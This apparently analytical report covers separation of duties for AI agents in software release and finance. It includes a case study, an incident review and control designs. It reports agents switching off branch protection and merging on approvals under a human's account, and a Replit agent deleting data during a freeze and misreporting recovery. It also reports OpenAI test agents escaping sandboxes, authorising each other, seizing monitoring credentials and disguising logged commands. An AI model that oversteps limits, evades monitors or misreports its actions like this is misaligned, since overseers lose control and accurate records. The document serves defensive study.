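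Once the team was working under the rule, lifting and restoring it became quicker. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, scripts lifted the restriction on administrators before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards, under an emergency change the company had recorded.

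During the transition, 17 merges broke the rule. Thirteen were approved afterwards and four never were. These cases are not equally serious, because auditors treat late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval. Every unapproved merge into a protected branch in this period matches a change to branch protection in the transcripts. This is fairly good evidence that GitHub's approval requirement worked when it was on, and that the weakness was that agents could turn it off.

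Switching off protection also let the merge script merge four pull requests on 1 October that GitHub would otherwise have blocked. The script misread the test results and recorded all four as passing, but three had failed the required test and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the changes may not have caused the failure. But the company's change log now contained four false entries, which an auditor might have relied on.

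### Seven merges in 58 seconds

The rule covered main and production, but not the branches where agents prepared their work. On 14 October it therefore applied to only one of eight stacked pull requests in which agent sessions had redesigned the user interface. The bottom one would merge into main, and each of the others into the branch of the one below it. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review of at least 459 characters for each.

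The orchestrator then merged the top seven pull requests, starting from the top, with a single command that took 58 seconds. Each merge added a new revision to the pull request below, and the engineer's approval did not cover that revision, so six of the seven merged on out-of-date approvals. Tests on those six new revisions all passed, but they began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, too late to block them.

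The last step worked properly. The bottom pull request now contained the whole redesign, with 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. GitHub cancelled the pull request's earlier approval because the revision had changed. It merged into main only after the engineer approved the new revision and the test passed.

Manji considers this a reasonable way to work, since the gate covered the combined change before it reached main and the company's rule allowed it. The weakness is in the evidence, because the history attributes seven merges to the technical lead although an agent planned and carried them out. An engineer who had just approved the eight parts may also have reviewed the whole less carefully, and the records are not enough to tell whether this happened.

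### Corrections that existed only in writing

When an agent did something wrong, the usual response was to write a rule in a file for agents to read in later sessions. Manji examined 45 such corrections from late September and early October. Three were fully enforced by a mechanism, seven were partly enforced, and 35 were only text. A model helped classify them and no second person checked the results, so the exact split is uncertain, but most would probably still count as unenforced in a more generous recount.

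In August, a worker merged two pull requests despite instructions to do research and take no action. The team learned of the merges from a routine query, not from the worker's report, which shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. The branch protection in place since 3 October would stop a session from merging unapproved work into main, but not from merging an approved pull request when the session's instructions forbade it, because GitHub has no information about those instructions.

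### What the engineers checked

In a short survey, the engineers rated from one to five whether they had read and understood every changed line. E1 answered 3 and E2 answered 4. E1's review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. E1 then read the findings, checked them and decided whether to approve. An approval from E1 therefore meant that a person had judged an agent's findings, which the 71 approvals alone cannot show, but it did not mean that the person had read all the code. Correlated errors could still get through, because E1 might never notice a fault that the review agent missed.

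Both engineers said review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the code itself. E1 checked claims against real data, and E2 tried values at the limits of what the code should accept. In one case, an agent's test had passed the automated run, "green by luck", but it failed three of the five times E1 ran it, and the agent's change was fixed before it merged. E2 said review added little when it meant only reading the changes, "like a model would". Similarly, in the Python experiment, people fixed most of the hidden defects they had exposed with a test and very few of the others.

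Two of E1's approvals show that an approval gate can fail to enforce a person's sound, informed decision. On 16 October, just after the study period, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests merged through the lead's account without the fix. E1 could have blocked the merges by requesting changes instead of approving.

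The strict rule about revisions also created work of little value. From 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code changed after approval, affecting about a quarter of pull requests. Only 26 cancellations came from new commits on top of the approved version. Another 29 came from bringing a branch up to date with main, and 51 followed operations that rewrote the branch's history. E1 described approving unchanged edits again as "close to zero effort". Cancelling approvals is still worthwhile, but because some approvals are repeats, a simple count of them is a poor measure of how much reviewing people did.

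Reviewers also asked for changes on 5.2% of pull requests after 28 September, up from 2.7%. The increase is weak evidence that the rule led to some real objections, although the company's tests and workload were changing at the same time.

### How much one company can show

The study covers one repository, and GitHub enforced the rule on main for only the last two weeks of the study. Manji directed the agents and chose which incidents to record. Manji also manages the two engineers who answered the survey, so they may have held back criticism. Claude helped analyse the data and draft the paper, and agents helped write the change log, one of the sources for dates and causes. No auditor has assessed the evidence, so Manji's view of how an auditor would read these approvals is a prediction.

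The central finding is less vulnerable to these problems than the rest. Manji recomputed the gate from GitHub's own data and matched the lead's approvals to commands in saved transcripts, and the result is unflattering to the person who reported it. An engineer could rerun the check to test the gate results. The study does not compare faults in the 71 changes with faults in the others, so it is not evidence that those changes were worse.

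The conditions for this problem are common, though how often it occurs at other companies is unknown. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Agents operated under a human user's identity at 31% of organisations and used shared service accounts at 43%. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) takes its title from the survey's best-known figure, the 68% who could not distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". Some of them may have been able to do so fairly well, so the title may overstate the problem. A company that sells identity management for agents paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

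Some products also post agents' words under people's names by design. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of four coding tools with their vendors' legal terms. It found that Claude Code posts replies to review comments through the user's own GitHub account, with only a label in the text to show that an agent wrote them. A company could therefore end up in Bashi AI's position without choosing to share an account.

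### Is this just password sharing?

A sceptic could say the study describes an old fault, because people have long borrowed logins and the lead's account had too much power before any agent used it. Manji largely agrees, and writes that agents created no new kind of control failure.

In one serious precedent, investigators alleged that a deputy manager at Punjab National Bank in India had passwords that let the same person send and approve a payment guarantee. Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018), a Reuters report, put the fraudulent transactions at about $1.8 billion between 2011 and 2017. A senior executive at the bank explained that busy staff did each other's work as a shortcut.

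In Manji's view, agents change how often such weaknesses are used. An official quoted in the Reuters report counted at least 150 fraudulent guarantees over seven years, or roughly one every 17 days. At Bashi AI there was no sign of bad intent, but an occasional shortcut had become the normal way of working, and agents submitted the approvals behind 71 merges in two weeks, about five a day.

The objection is strongest when applied to the remedy, because giving each agent its own account is ordinary security practice. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends replacing impersonation with delegated authority. Under delegated authority, an agent acts on a person's behalf but remains identifiable as an agent. At Bashi AI, this would have shown immediately that agent sessions had submitted the 71 approvals.

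But it would not have revealed who decided. When someone borrows a colleague's password, an investigator can at least look for the person who used it and ask what they checked. An agent could still approve a change from its own account after the lead had read it carefully, after the lead had given a one-word instruction, or without any human involvement. A note by the agent saying that the lead had agreed would not prove that the lead had decided, since the agent could write it without asking. Manji concludes that people need to submit their decisions through a channel that no agent can use.

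Bashi AI had not yet made that change when the paper came out. Three days after the study period ended, its agents were still using the lead's account, and the company planned to give them their own identity before the auditor arrived.

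## Incident reports in which one agent or account held too many roles

Bashi AI ended up with misleading approval records. At other companies, an agent or account with too many roles has deleted live data, caused an outage or broken into another company's systems. Reports on these incidents usually show who proposed the action, who carried it out, and whether anyone else had to approve it.

### Replit and AWS

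In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit lets people write and host software in a browser. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data.

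The agent was supposed to propose changes for Lemkin to approve. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent already had access to the live database, so it could delete the data alone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also promised easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separate databases reduce what the agent can damage when nobody is checking, but none of these changes adds a second approver, which someone working alone doesn't have.

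AWS had plenty of people who could have approved changes. In December 2025 a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. According to the newspaper, such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but these did not.

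Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access.

The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Amazon's explains why nobody stopped the deletion and the newspaper's explains why anyone attempted it. Amazon's version is more worrying for separation of duties, because it means the approval requirement depended on a permission setting that was wrong without anyone noticing. Amazon's claim that AI's involvement was a coincidence is less certain. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but might have been less likely to think of deletion as a fix.

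### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and has published a few entries. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Another tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to agents taking more initiative than the user intended.

In several examples adapted from the log, the user had approved something, but not the action the agent took. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent treated the request as approval for an action it had chosen itself.

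In another example, a deployment command failed an automatic check, so the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. The check was separate from the agent, but the agent could decide whether to run the check. Agents at Bashi AI could similarly decide whether branch protection applied.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier can deny an agent's actions. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over. If no one is available, the session ends. Without this limit, an agent could keep trying until something got through. The classifier misses 17% of real overeager actions, so at least one of three independent attempts would get through about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that has denied one action will often deny a similar one.

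The published entries don't include how many incidents the log holds, or whether the attempted migrations went through.

### Agents that authorised each other at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test, ExploitGym, asked each agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden value as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products, including Auto-review. Therefore, no second party approved individual actions. OpenAI relied instead on keeping each agent inside a sandbox and away from the other agents.

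That isolation had a weakness from the start, because many agents shared a credential for an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began using this ordinary access in May to leave notes for each other on the server. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July, but within days agents had found another way to leave notes.

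The evaluation group METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents developed something like an approval process. They posted messages such as HOLD, STOP and VETO, and one agent coordinated much of the work by assigning tasks. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and invited the others to consent or object. Another agent told it not to send the email.

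One agent could also get another to proceed with an action it had declined to take. An agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face's systems either, so its approval did not authorise the action, even though a log of the exchange would show a proposer, a separate approver and a decision. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

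This is also some of the best evidence on whether agents running on the same model will cooperate against their operator. Hundreds did, without any bribe or threat. Others refused, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. So agents on one model don't always share an aim, but a company can't rely on enough of them refusing. The test launched tens of thousands of agents and most never used the board, so the figure of 700 out of 1,200 isn't a general rate of collusion. The agents that did use the board were often stuck, and 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

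The agents also manipulated the evidence that a reviewer would see. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the hidden value. METR found that agents had made one command look like another in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be right if the logs accurately stored a command other than the one that ran. An auditor relying on such a log would need a separate record from the operating system.

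At Hugging Face, agents with a stolen key changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request. Nobody merged it, but opening it started the repository's automated workflow, which ran the agents' code. A required approval would have blocked the merge, but it would have come too late to stop the code from running. Companies that assume a change takes effect only when it is merged may overlook what their systems do as soon as someone proposes it.

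### Who could stop the test

People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

After the package server failed on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling this response did not know how significant the message board was. Other people had seen that part of the problem, but they did not decide whether to restart testing.

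In a further incident on July 19, agents gained control of parts of the test itself. Agents running on a different internal model found key material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. An alert came at 12:03 UTC. Over the next five hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. They also replaced parts of a running evaluation with versions they controlled, including the points other agents were connecting to. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37.

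By then, agents could propose and carry out actions, and they had some control over the systems meant to test and monitor them. They might have been able to tamper with an approver added inside that environment too.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the July 19 alert, a pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before agents read the secrets. Responders who are unsure should now stop a test, whereas in June uncertainty left the test running. Jing's policy gate similarly treats an unanswered request as a denial.

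### Two failures without AI agents

The same weaknesses existed before AI agents. In the xz backdoor, one account held too many roles. Lasse Collin had maintained xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, largely alone. From 2021, an account named Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the power to merge changes and publish releases, and in early 2024 published two versions containing a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual.

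The Jia Tan account had a record of more than two years of mostly good work, far longer than the 60 days that Meta requires of its runbooks. Nobody has publicly established whether the name belonged to one person or a team. The supporting accounts may have belonged to the same party, which would mean that it used several apparently independent accounts to help put itself in charge. Collin later regained control, removing the attacker, and published a clean version, but a project with one active maintainer still has nobody to approve that maintainer's releases.

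Attackers broke into the system that SolarWinds used to compile Orion, its network management software. During a build, their program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it in 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update. Even if a developer wrote a sound change and a colleague reviewed it carefully, customers would still receive code that neither had seen.

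The xz backdoor partly shared this weakness, because some of the code that activated it was in the release files but not in the public repository. OpenAI found a similar attempt in July. Agents stored their own content under the name of a trusted software image, so a system that later requested that image could have received their content instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran it. In all three cases, approval of the source code or the name did not cover what would run. SolarWinds responded by building its software in separate environments, with different people controlling access, and comparing the results. Other checks can link a finished build to its source.

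A deployment system can also reverse a human decision by accident. In a write-up of an outage that affected ChatGPT and other services, OpenAI describes engineers rolling back a faulty configuration. A bug kept the deployment system from properly blocking that configuration, so an automated deployment applied it again without anyone's approval and caused a second outage. The write-up doesn't mention an AI agent, but a deployment system that acts on outdated approval would be just as risky if an agent had prepared the change.

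| Incident | Who proposed, approved and executed | Split on paper | What was missing | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent, alone | The user had to permit changes | Enforcement of the freeze | Separate development and live databases |
| AWS | Kiro, with an engineer's permissions | A second person's approval | A requirement that applied to this access | Mandatory peer review |
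| Anthropic's log | The agent, after a vaguer request from a user | In one case, a check before deployment | A check that the agent could not skip | A classifier that can deny actions |
| OpenAI | Agents, sometimes with another agent's "GO" | Isolation, and staff who could stop the test | Clear authority to stop and restart | Rules on pausing and restarting |
| xz | One maintainer account | None for releases | A second person to check releases | The original maintainer regained control |
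| SolarWinds | Staff handled the source, and attackers altered the build | Source control and signed releases | A comparison between source and build | Separate builds, then a comparison |

### What incident reports leave out

Companies write incident reports when something goes wrong, so the reports don't show how often the same arrangement caused no harm. Suppose 95% of companies let agents act without a second approver and this has no effect on safety. Five incidents picked at random would all lack a second approver about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A list of failures with the same missing control therefore can't establish how much risk its absence adds, even when it is clear how that absence contributed to each failure.

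It is also hard to know whether one more approval would have helped. An AWS colleague might well have refused to delete a live environment. Another reviewer of SolarWinds' source code would have seen the same clean file the others saw. At OpenAI, people looked at the test in June and let it continue. Even requiring approval for each action might not have been enough, since testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

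OpenAI tried to find out whether a second party would have made a difference in its own incident. It ran Auto-review on some of the agents' transcripts and found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. It also estimated that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight from the incident. The results suggest that a second party could have helped if someone had acted on the alerts.

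Most of these accounts come from the companies involved. METR took no payment from OpenAI and read transcripts directly, but its investigation did not cover the July 19 events or OpenAI's own response, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised OpenAI's technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and including none of its employees' reasoning. The second omission matters more for separation of duties, because clearer authority would have helped on June 27 only if the on-call staff lacked the authority to stop the test. They may instead have lacked information that another team had, or understood the risk and accepted it.

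## Designs for rebuilding the control in software release and in finance

Suppose a lender gives a coding agent an administrator account on GitHub, and gives a payments agent the logins for the lender's supplier records and bank. Either agent could complete a harmful action alone. The lender can prevent most such actions with settings that code platforms and banks already offer, but several important GitHub settings are off by default.

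### A change to the code that calculates revenue

Late fees are part of the lender's revenue, so an error in the fee formula also causes an error in its accounts. Ana asks the coding agent to fix the formula.

The lender starts by giving the agent its own account, which can push code to working branches but has no administrator rights. The agent runs on a machine that holds nobody else's credentials. It therefore can't submit an approval in Ben's name. But Ana could still have the agent open the pull request and then approve it from a personal account. SLSA warns about this and tells companies to keep track of everyone who can both review code and control a bot. It says a common remedy is to bar bots from writing or reviewing code, or to require more human reviews.

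The lender wants the agent to write code, so it uses a list of code owners, the people who must approve changes to particular files. The lender names Ben and one other engineer as owners of the fee code and leaves out Ana, the agent and any AI reviewer. If everyone on the team directed agents, the lender would need approvals from two people instead. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, GitHub reads the list from the branch the change will be merged into, so the agent can't make itself an owner in the same pull request.

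The list can fail without anyone noticing. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and a later line overrides an earlier one that matches the same file. If a file has no owner, approval from anyone with write access is enough. An agent could put new fee rules in a folder that nobody owns, or change a shared rounding function that the fee code uses. The safest arrangement is a default owner for the whole repository, with narrow exceptions, and a human owner for the list itself.

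Ben might also spot a small mistake, correct it on the agent's branch and then approve the pull request. His approval counts because the agent opened the pull request, although nobody else has checked his edit. GitHub can require someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. That setting doesn't cancel earlier approvals, so GitHub recommends also cancelling them for companies worried about someone slipping new code into an approved change. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* rates the lack of this protection as low severity. That seems too low for an agent that can push new code seconds after an approval. Neither setting helps if one agent account pushes and another approves, so the lender still needs the owners list.

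Branch protection doesn't bind administrators by default. The lender applies it to them as well, and keeps the administrator's credential off every machine where an agent runs. The agent then can't switch protection off for ten seconds, as a script did at Bashi AI. However, an account with ordinary write access has other ways around the rules:

- It can mark a required test as passed, unless the lender specifies which app must report the result.
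- It may be able to edit the workflow so that the test never runs, because GitHub accepts a skipped test as well as a successful one. The workflow files therefore need a human owner.
- It can dismiss a reviewer's objection if the reviewer is unavailable, unless the lender restricts who may do so.

Finally, a merge queue tests each approved change together with the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it. This catches changes that work separately but fail together, for example if one agent starts storing the fee rate as 5 while another agent's formula expects 0.05. It could prevent some of the repeated approvals seen at Bashi AI, because authors no longer have to bring their branches up to date themselves. But the queue only runs tests, so it misses any conflict the tests don't cover.

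### From the merge to the customer's bill

Ben reviewed source code, but the lender's servers run a program built from it. A build service can produce provenance, a signed record of where, when and how it built the program. This record is often an in-toto attestation, which Legit Security's *SLSA provenance blog series part 2 deeper dive into SLSA provenance* describes as a signed document that attaches such information to a particular piece of software.

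A signature shows who issued the record, but not whether the lender should deploy the program. VirtusLab's *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations*, a software company's guide, advises comparing the record's contents with expected values. For the late-fee fix, the deployment system would check that:

1. the program's digest matches the one in the record;
2. the signature belongs to the lender's build service;
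3. the source came from the lender's own repository;
4. the build started from the protected branch.

The practical guide *Verified Builds* says these checks must run at deployment, because a check inside the pipeline that built the program proves nothing. It also warns against identifying a program by a label such as "latest", because an attacker could move the label to a different program.

These checks stop an agent from deploying something it built on its own machine or from an unreviewed branch, but they don't stop a bad change that passed review. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a conference presentation, lists malicious but properly built source code and business-logic flaws among the problems that provenance can't solve alone. A wrong fee formula is an example of a business-logic flaw.

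SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish the results but can't write to the source repository or get inside trusted systems. A coding agent can write to the repository, so provenance is useful here only with the review rules. Provenance might not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, since those attackers were inside the build system and could perhaps have obtained a valid signature. The expected values that provenance is checked against also need protection, or an agent could add its own copy of the repository to them. SLSA suggests requiring two authorised people to approve changes to these values.

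The lender can also require a person to approve the deployment, so that a merge doesn't go live automatically. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a setting that pauses a deployment and withholds the production credentials until a named reviewer approves it. By default, though, administrators can bypass the review, and people can approve deployments they started unless the lender turns on a separate option to prevent it.

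A staged release sends the new code to a small share of customers first. This limits the damage but may not reveal a rare fault. If 40,000 loans incur late fees each month and the new formula gets one in 2,000 wrong, a release to 1% of them covers 400 loans, and the chance that it includes at least one wrong fee is about 18% (1 − 0.9995⁴⁰⁰).

For revenue code, a better check is to run both the old and new formulas on all 40,000 loans and compare the results before charging anyone. About 20 wrong fees would appear among the differences. If the fix was also meant to change 600 fees, there would be about 620 differences, and a person who recalculated 30 of them from the loan contracts would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one wrong fee. Sorting the differences by cause should raise that chance.

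If a fault still gets through, rollback restores the earlier program but doesn't refund customers or correct the accounts, so the lender also needs a list of every fee the faulty version calculated. An on-call engineer should be able to restore the last approved build without new approval, because waiting would prolong the harm.

### A change to a supplier's bank details

The payments agent receives an email, apparently from the company that prints the lender's statements, saying that the company has changed banks. The agent updates the supplier record and prepares a payment of $18,400 for a genuine invoice. A fraudster wrote the email, so the agent can cause a loss without intending any harm.

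The lender gives the agent a credential that can draft changes to supplier records and prepare payments, but can't activate the changes or release the money. A treasury officer releases payments through the bank's own system, with a login the agent can't access. The bank is best placed to enforce this split, because the agent may be able to change the lender's software. The agent can no longer pay the fraudster alone, but the officer might still approve the payment, because the supplier, invoice and amount are correct and only the account number is wrong.

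Before the new details take effect, an employee therefore has to call the printer and ask it to read out the account number. The phone number should come from the original contract, and must not come from the email or from a supplier record that the agent can edit. The call catches a false email, as well as an account number that the agent typed incorrectly. It doesn't help if the printer's own employee is part of the fraud.

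A delay of, say, three working days before the first payment to a new account gives the printer time to object. The lender should notify the printer at its old address when the delay begins, because otherwise the delay helps only if somebody happens to notice the change.

Calling suppliers and approving every payment would take too long for small, routine bills, so the lender sets value limits. The agent might be allowed to make payments of up to $1,000 each to confirmed accounts without a person's approval. Many small payments could still add up to a large sum, so the lender also limits the total across all suppliers to $20,000 in any 30-day period. A calendar-month limit would be weaker, since the agent could spend the full amount on the last day of one month and again on the first day of the next.

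A limit on each agent also fails if the agent can start more agents. *L3M*, an agent system developed at Amazon, solves this for computing budgets by making an agent lend part of its own budget to each agent it starts. The same rule would work for money. If an agent with a $20,000 limit started four helpers and gave each $4,000, it would have $4,000 left, and the five together could still spend only $20,000.

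The lender then reconciles its accounts with data directly from the bank, which the agent can read but not write. The check has to compare the destination account with the one that the employee confirmed by phone, as well as comparing amounts, because the accounts and the bank would both show $18,400 to the printer even if the payment went to the wrong account. Reconciliation exposes payments that an agent hid or mislabelled, but only after the money has left.

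Last, somebody reviews a random sample of the small payments, and the agent must not be able to predict or choose the sample. Suppose the agent makes 20 false payments of $1,000, reaching the limit, and the reviewer samples 10% of all small payments. The sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one false payment (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the reviewer recognises only half of the false payments they see, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A single false payment would probably go undetected, so the limit on small payments should be an amount the lender can afford to lose.

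### Splits built into the agent's runtime

Three designs from 2026 build separation of duties into the software that runs agents or supplies them with information. The evidence for them ranges from machine-checked proofs to a written specification.

*L3M* gives each agent a grant, which lists what it may do. An agent can pass on part of its grant to agents it starts, but can't add to its own. *L3M* recommends, but doesn't require, using separate agents to build and run a program. The builder can write and compile code but has no authority to run the result. The runner receives the program by its digest and can run it but not change it. If planted instructions take over the builder, the harmful program can't run until somebody hands it to the runner. But compiling can also execute code, so the build still needs a sandbox.

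The developers wrote *L3M* in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about the program. They proved that a new agent never starts with a larger grant than its parent's, and that no agent can grant itself authority. They also proved that, under the default settings, an action that is neither reversible nor limited in advance always goes to review. These proofs cover individual checks. The developers argue that the checks work together safely, but they haven't proved it. A person can also still grant too much or turn review off.

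The reviewer is another model with no tools, and a person decides only if the reviewer and the proposing agent still disagree after discussion. The developers tested this on 37 programming tasks. Review added a median of 8.6 seconds to each reviewed action and increased the number of model calls by about 85%, without clearly changing how many tasks succeeded. Only 2.4% of reviewed actions would have reached a person. When the reviewer initially objected, it called the action safe by the end of about 90% of second rounds. The test included no attacks, so most of these actions may well have been harmless, but a reviewer that is easy to persuade could produce the same result.

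Removing the riskiest tools reduced performance more. Agents solved 41.7% of the tasks with a command line and no review, but only 27.0% with tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance. Claude Code solved 59.5% with its permission checks off, though *L3M*'s developers hadn't yet tuned their system.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects the documents agents rely on, such as a purchasing policy. An agent that could publish a new version of that policy might raise its own payment limit. Under the system's rule, whoever writes a version can't publish it. The server enforces this when it receives the request, so a modified app can't avoid it. The rule applies only in "governed" mode. In the default mode, new documents are available to agents immediately. The system identifies people by their accounts, typically email addresses,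 so one agent with two accounts could still write and publish a version.

Sulpovar and colleagues tested how well ContextNest retrieves current documents, but not whether this split withstands an attack. On 30 questions designed to expose outdated documents, 97% of answers were correct with ContextNest and 90% to 93% with two ordinary keyword searches. They had scheduled a test of whether the system detects tampering but had not yet run it.

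*HGC* (Majid, 2026) addresses what happens when a company switches to another provider's agent. In its design, a "host" that the company controls keeps the permissions, approvals and history, while the agent only proposes actions. In one example, an agent proposes a purchase order, a manager approves it and the host sends it, but the connection fails before a reply arrives. The company then changes providers, and the new agent proposes the same purchase under a new identifier. The host blocks it until someone can check the purchasing system, which shows that the first order went through.

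By default, the host blocks every other controlled action in the same run while it waits, which could delay unrelated work. Majid argues informally that the design is safe and proposes 13 tests, but hasn't built it. The arguments assume that the agent can reach the purchasing system only through the host.

### Approval tiers and who controls them

A person can't examine everything an agent does, so a company needs tiers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions proceed alone, notifying someone of medium-risk actions, and requiring approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. Taken literally, this would send a $40 payment to a person, because the lender may not get the money back. *L3M* allows irreversible actions without review if a person has already limited what they can affect. That works better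 for small payments:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small possible harm** | Wording in an internal report: the agent acts alone | A small payment to a confirmed account, within the cumulative limit: the agent acts alone and a person samples later |
| **Large possible harm** | The late-fee formula: an owner approves, with a comparison of fees before release | New bank details or a large payment: a person confirms outside the system, and another releases the money |

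The company should judge harm by the worst plausible result, including the total from many repetitions. It should treat an action as reversible only if someone would notice the fault in time. A late fee that is 40 cents too high is easy to correct on the first day, but much harder after a year of bills and published accounts.

Simple categories can miss differences in risk. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts tools by whether they read, write or delete, so a spelling correction and a change to a revenue formula both count as writes. Sorting by file type has a similar weakness. SLSA gives the example of a company that exempts documentation from review, so an attacker avoids review by naming a harmful program "evil.md". SLSA recommends having no such exemptions. A company that wants tiers of review can't follow that advice fully, but it can make the strictest tier the default and require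 a reason for each exemption.

Whoever edits the tier rules decides which actions need a second party. If the coding agent could move the fee formula into the lowest tier, it could change the formula without Ben. The rules therefore need an owner who neither directs the agents nor benefits from faster approvals. In GitLab's system, only group owners can set group-wide rules, and project rules can only be stricter. If a persistent error prevents the system from determining which rule applies, the agent gets no tools. But GitLab sends approval requests to the person using the agent, so they don't add an independent approver.

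The rules also have to cover cases where an approver doesn't respond. AWS recommends passing the request to someone else or using a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is usually not to pay. For an urgent security fix, doing nothing may be dangerous, so the company should name a substitute approver in advance.

### What a decision record must contain

An approval record is useful evidence only if it shows what someone decided and how they checked it. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, reason and time. Majid would also record the exact action, whose authority the agent used, which policy applied and what happened afterwards. The record must distinguish a person's decision from an automated one. Combining these with the checks in the two designs gives a record like this:

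| Item | Late-fee formula | Supplier's bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The revision's digest | Supplier, old and new account numbers |
| Proposer | The coding agent, directed by Ana | The payments agent, and the email it acted on |
| Decision-maker | Ben, through a login no agent can use | A named employee, through a login no agent can use |
| Rule | The tier, and the version of the rules | The tier, and the version of the rules |
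| Evidence checked | Fees that Ben recalculated from loan contracts | A call to the number in the original contract |
| Time limit | When the approval expires | When the new details take effect |
| Result | The digest running on the servers | The destination account in the bank's data |

GitHub's records of the 71 approvals at Bashi AI didn't show who made the decision or what that person had checked.

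The evidence entry should give the source of each fact. AWS recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, while Anthropic hides it from its automatic approver. A company can include the reasoning if it labels it as the agent's claim and adds evidence the agent didn't supply. The deployment system or the bank should supply the result, and the agent must not be able to edit any part of the record. If the result is missing, the record should list it as unknown, since the payment may have gone through.

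### The cost in time and staff

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara run a small software firm. Ana directs the coding agent and Cara directs the payments agent. In a typical week, the coding agent opens 50 pull requests, four of which affect revenue, the payments agent prepares 40 payments, ten of which are above the limit, and one supplier changes its bank details. The times below are rough assumptions.

| Control | Who does it | Time per week | Delay |
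|---|---|---|---|
| Review of four revenue changes | Ben | 3 hours | Up to a day |
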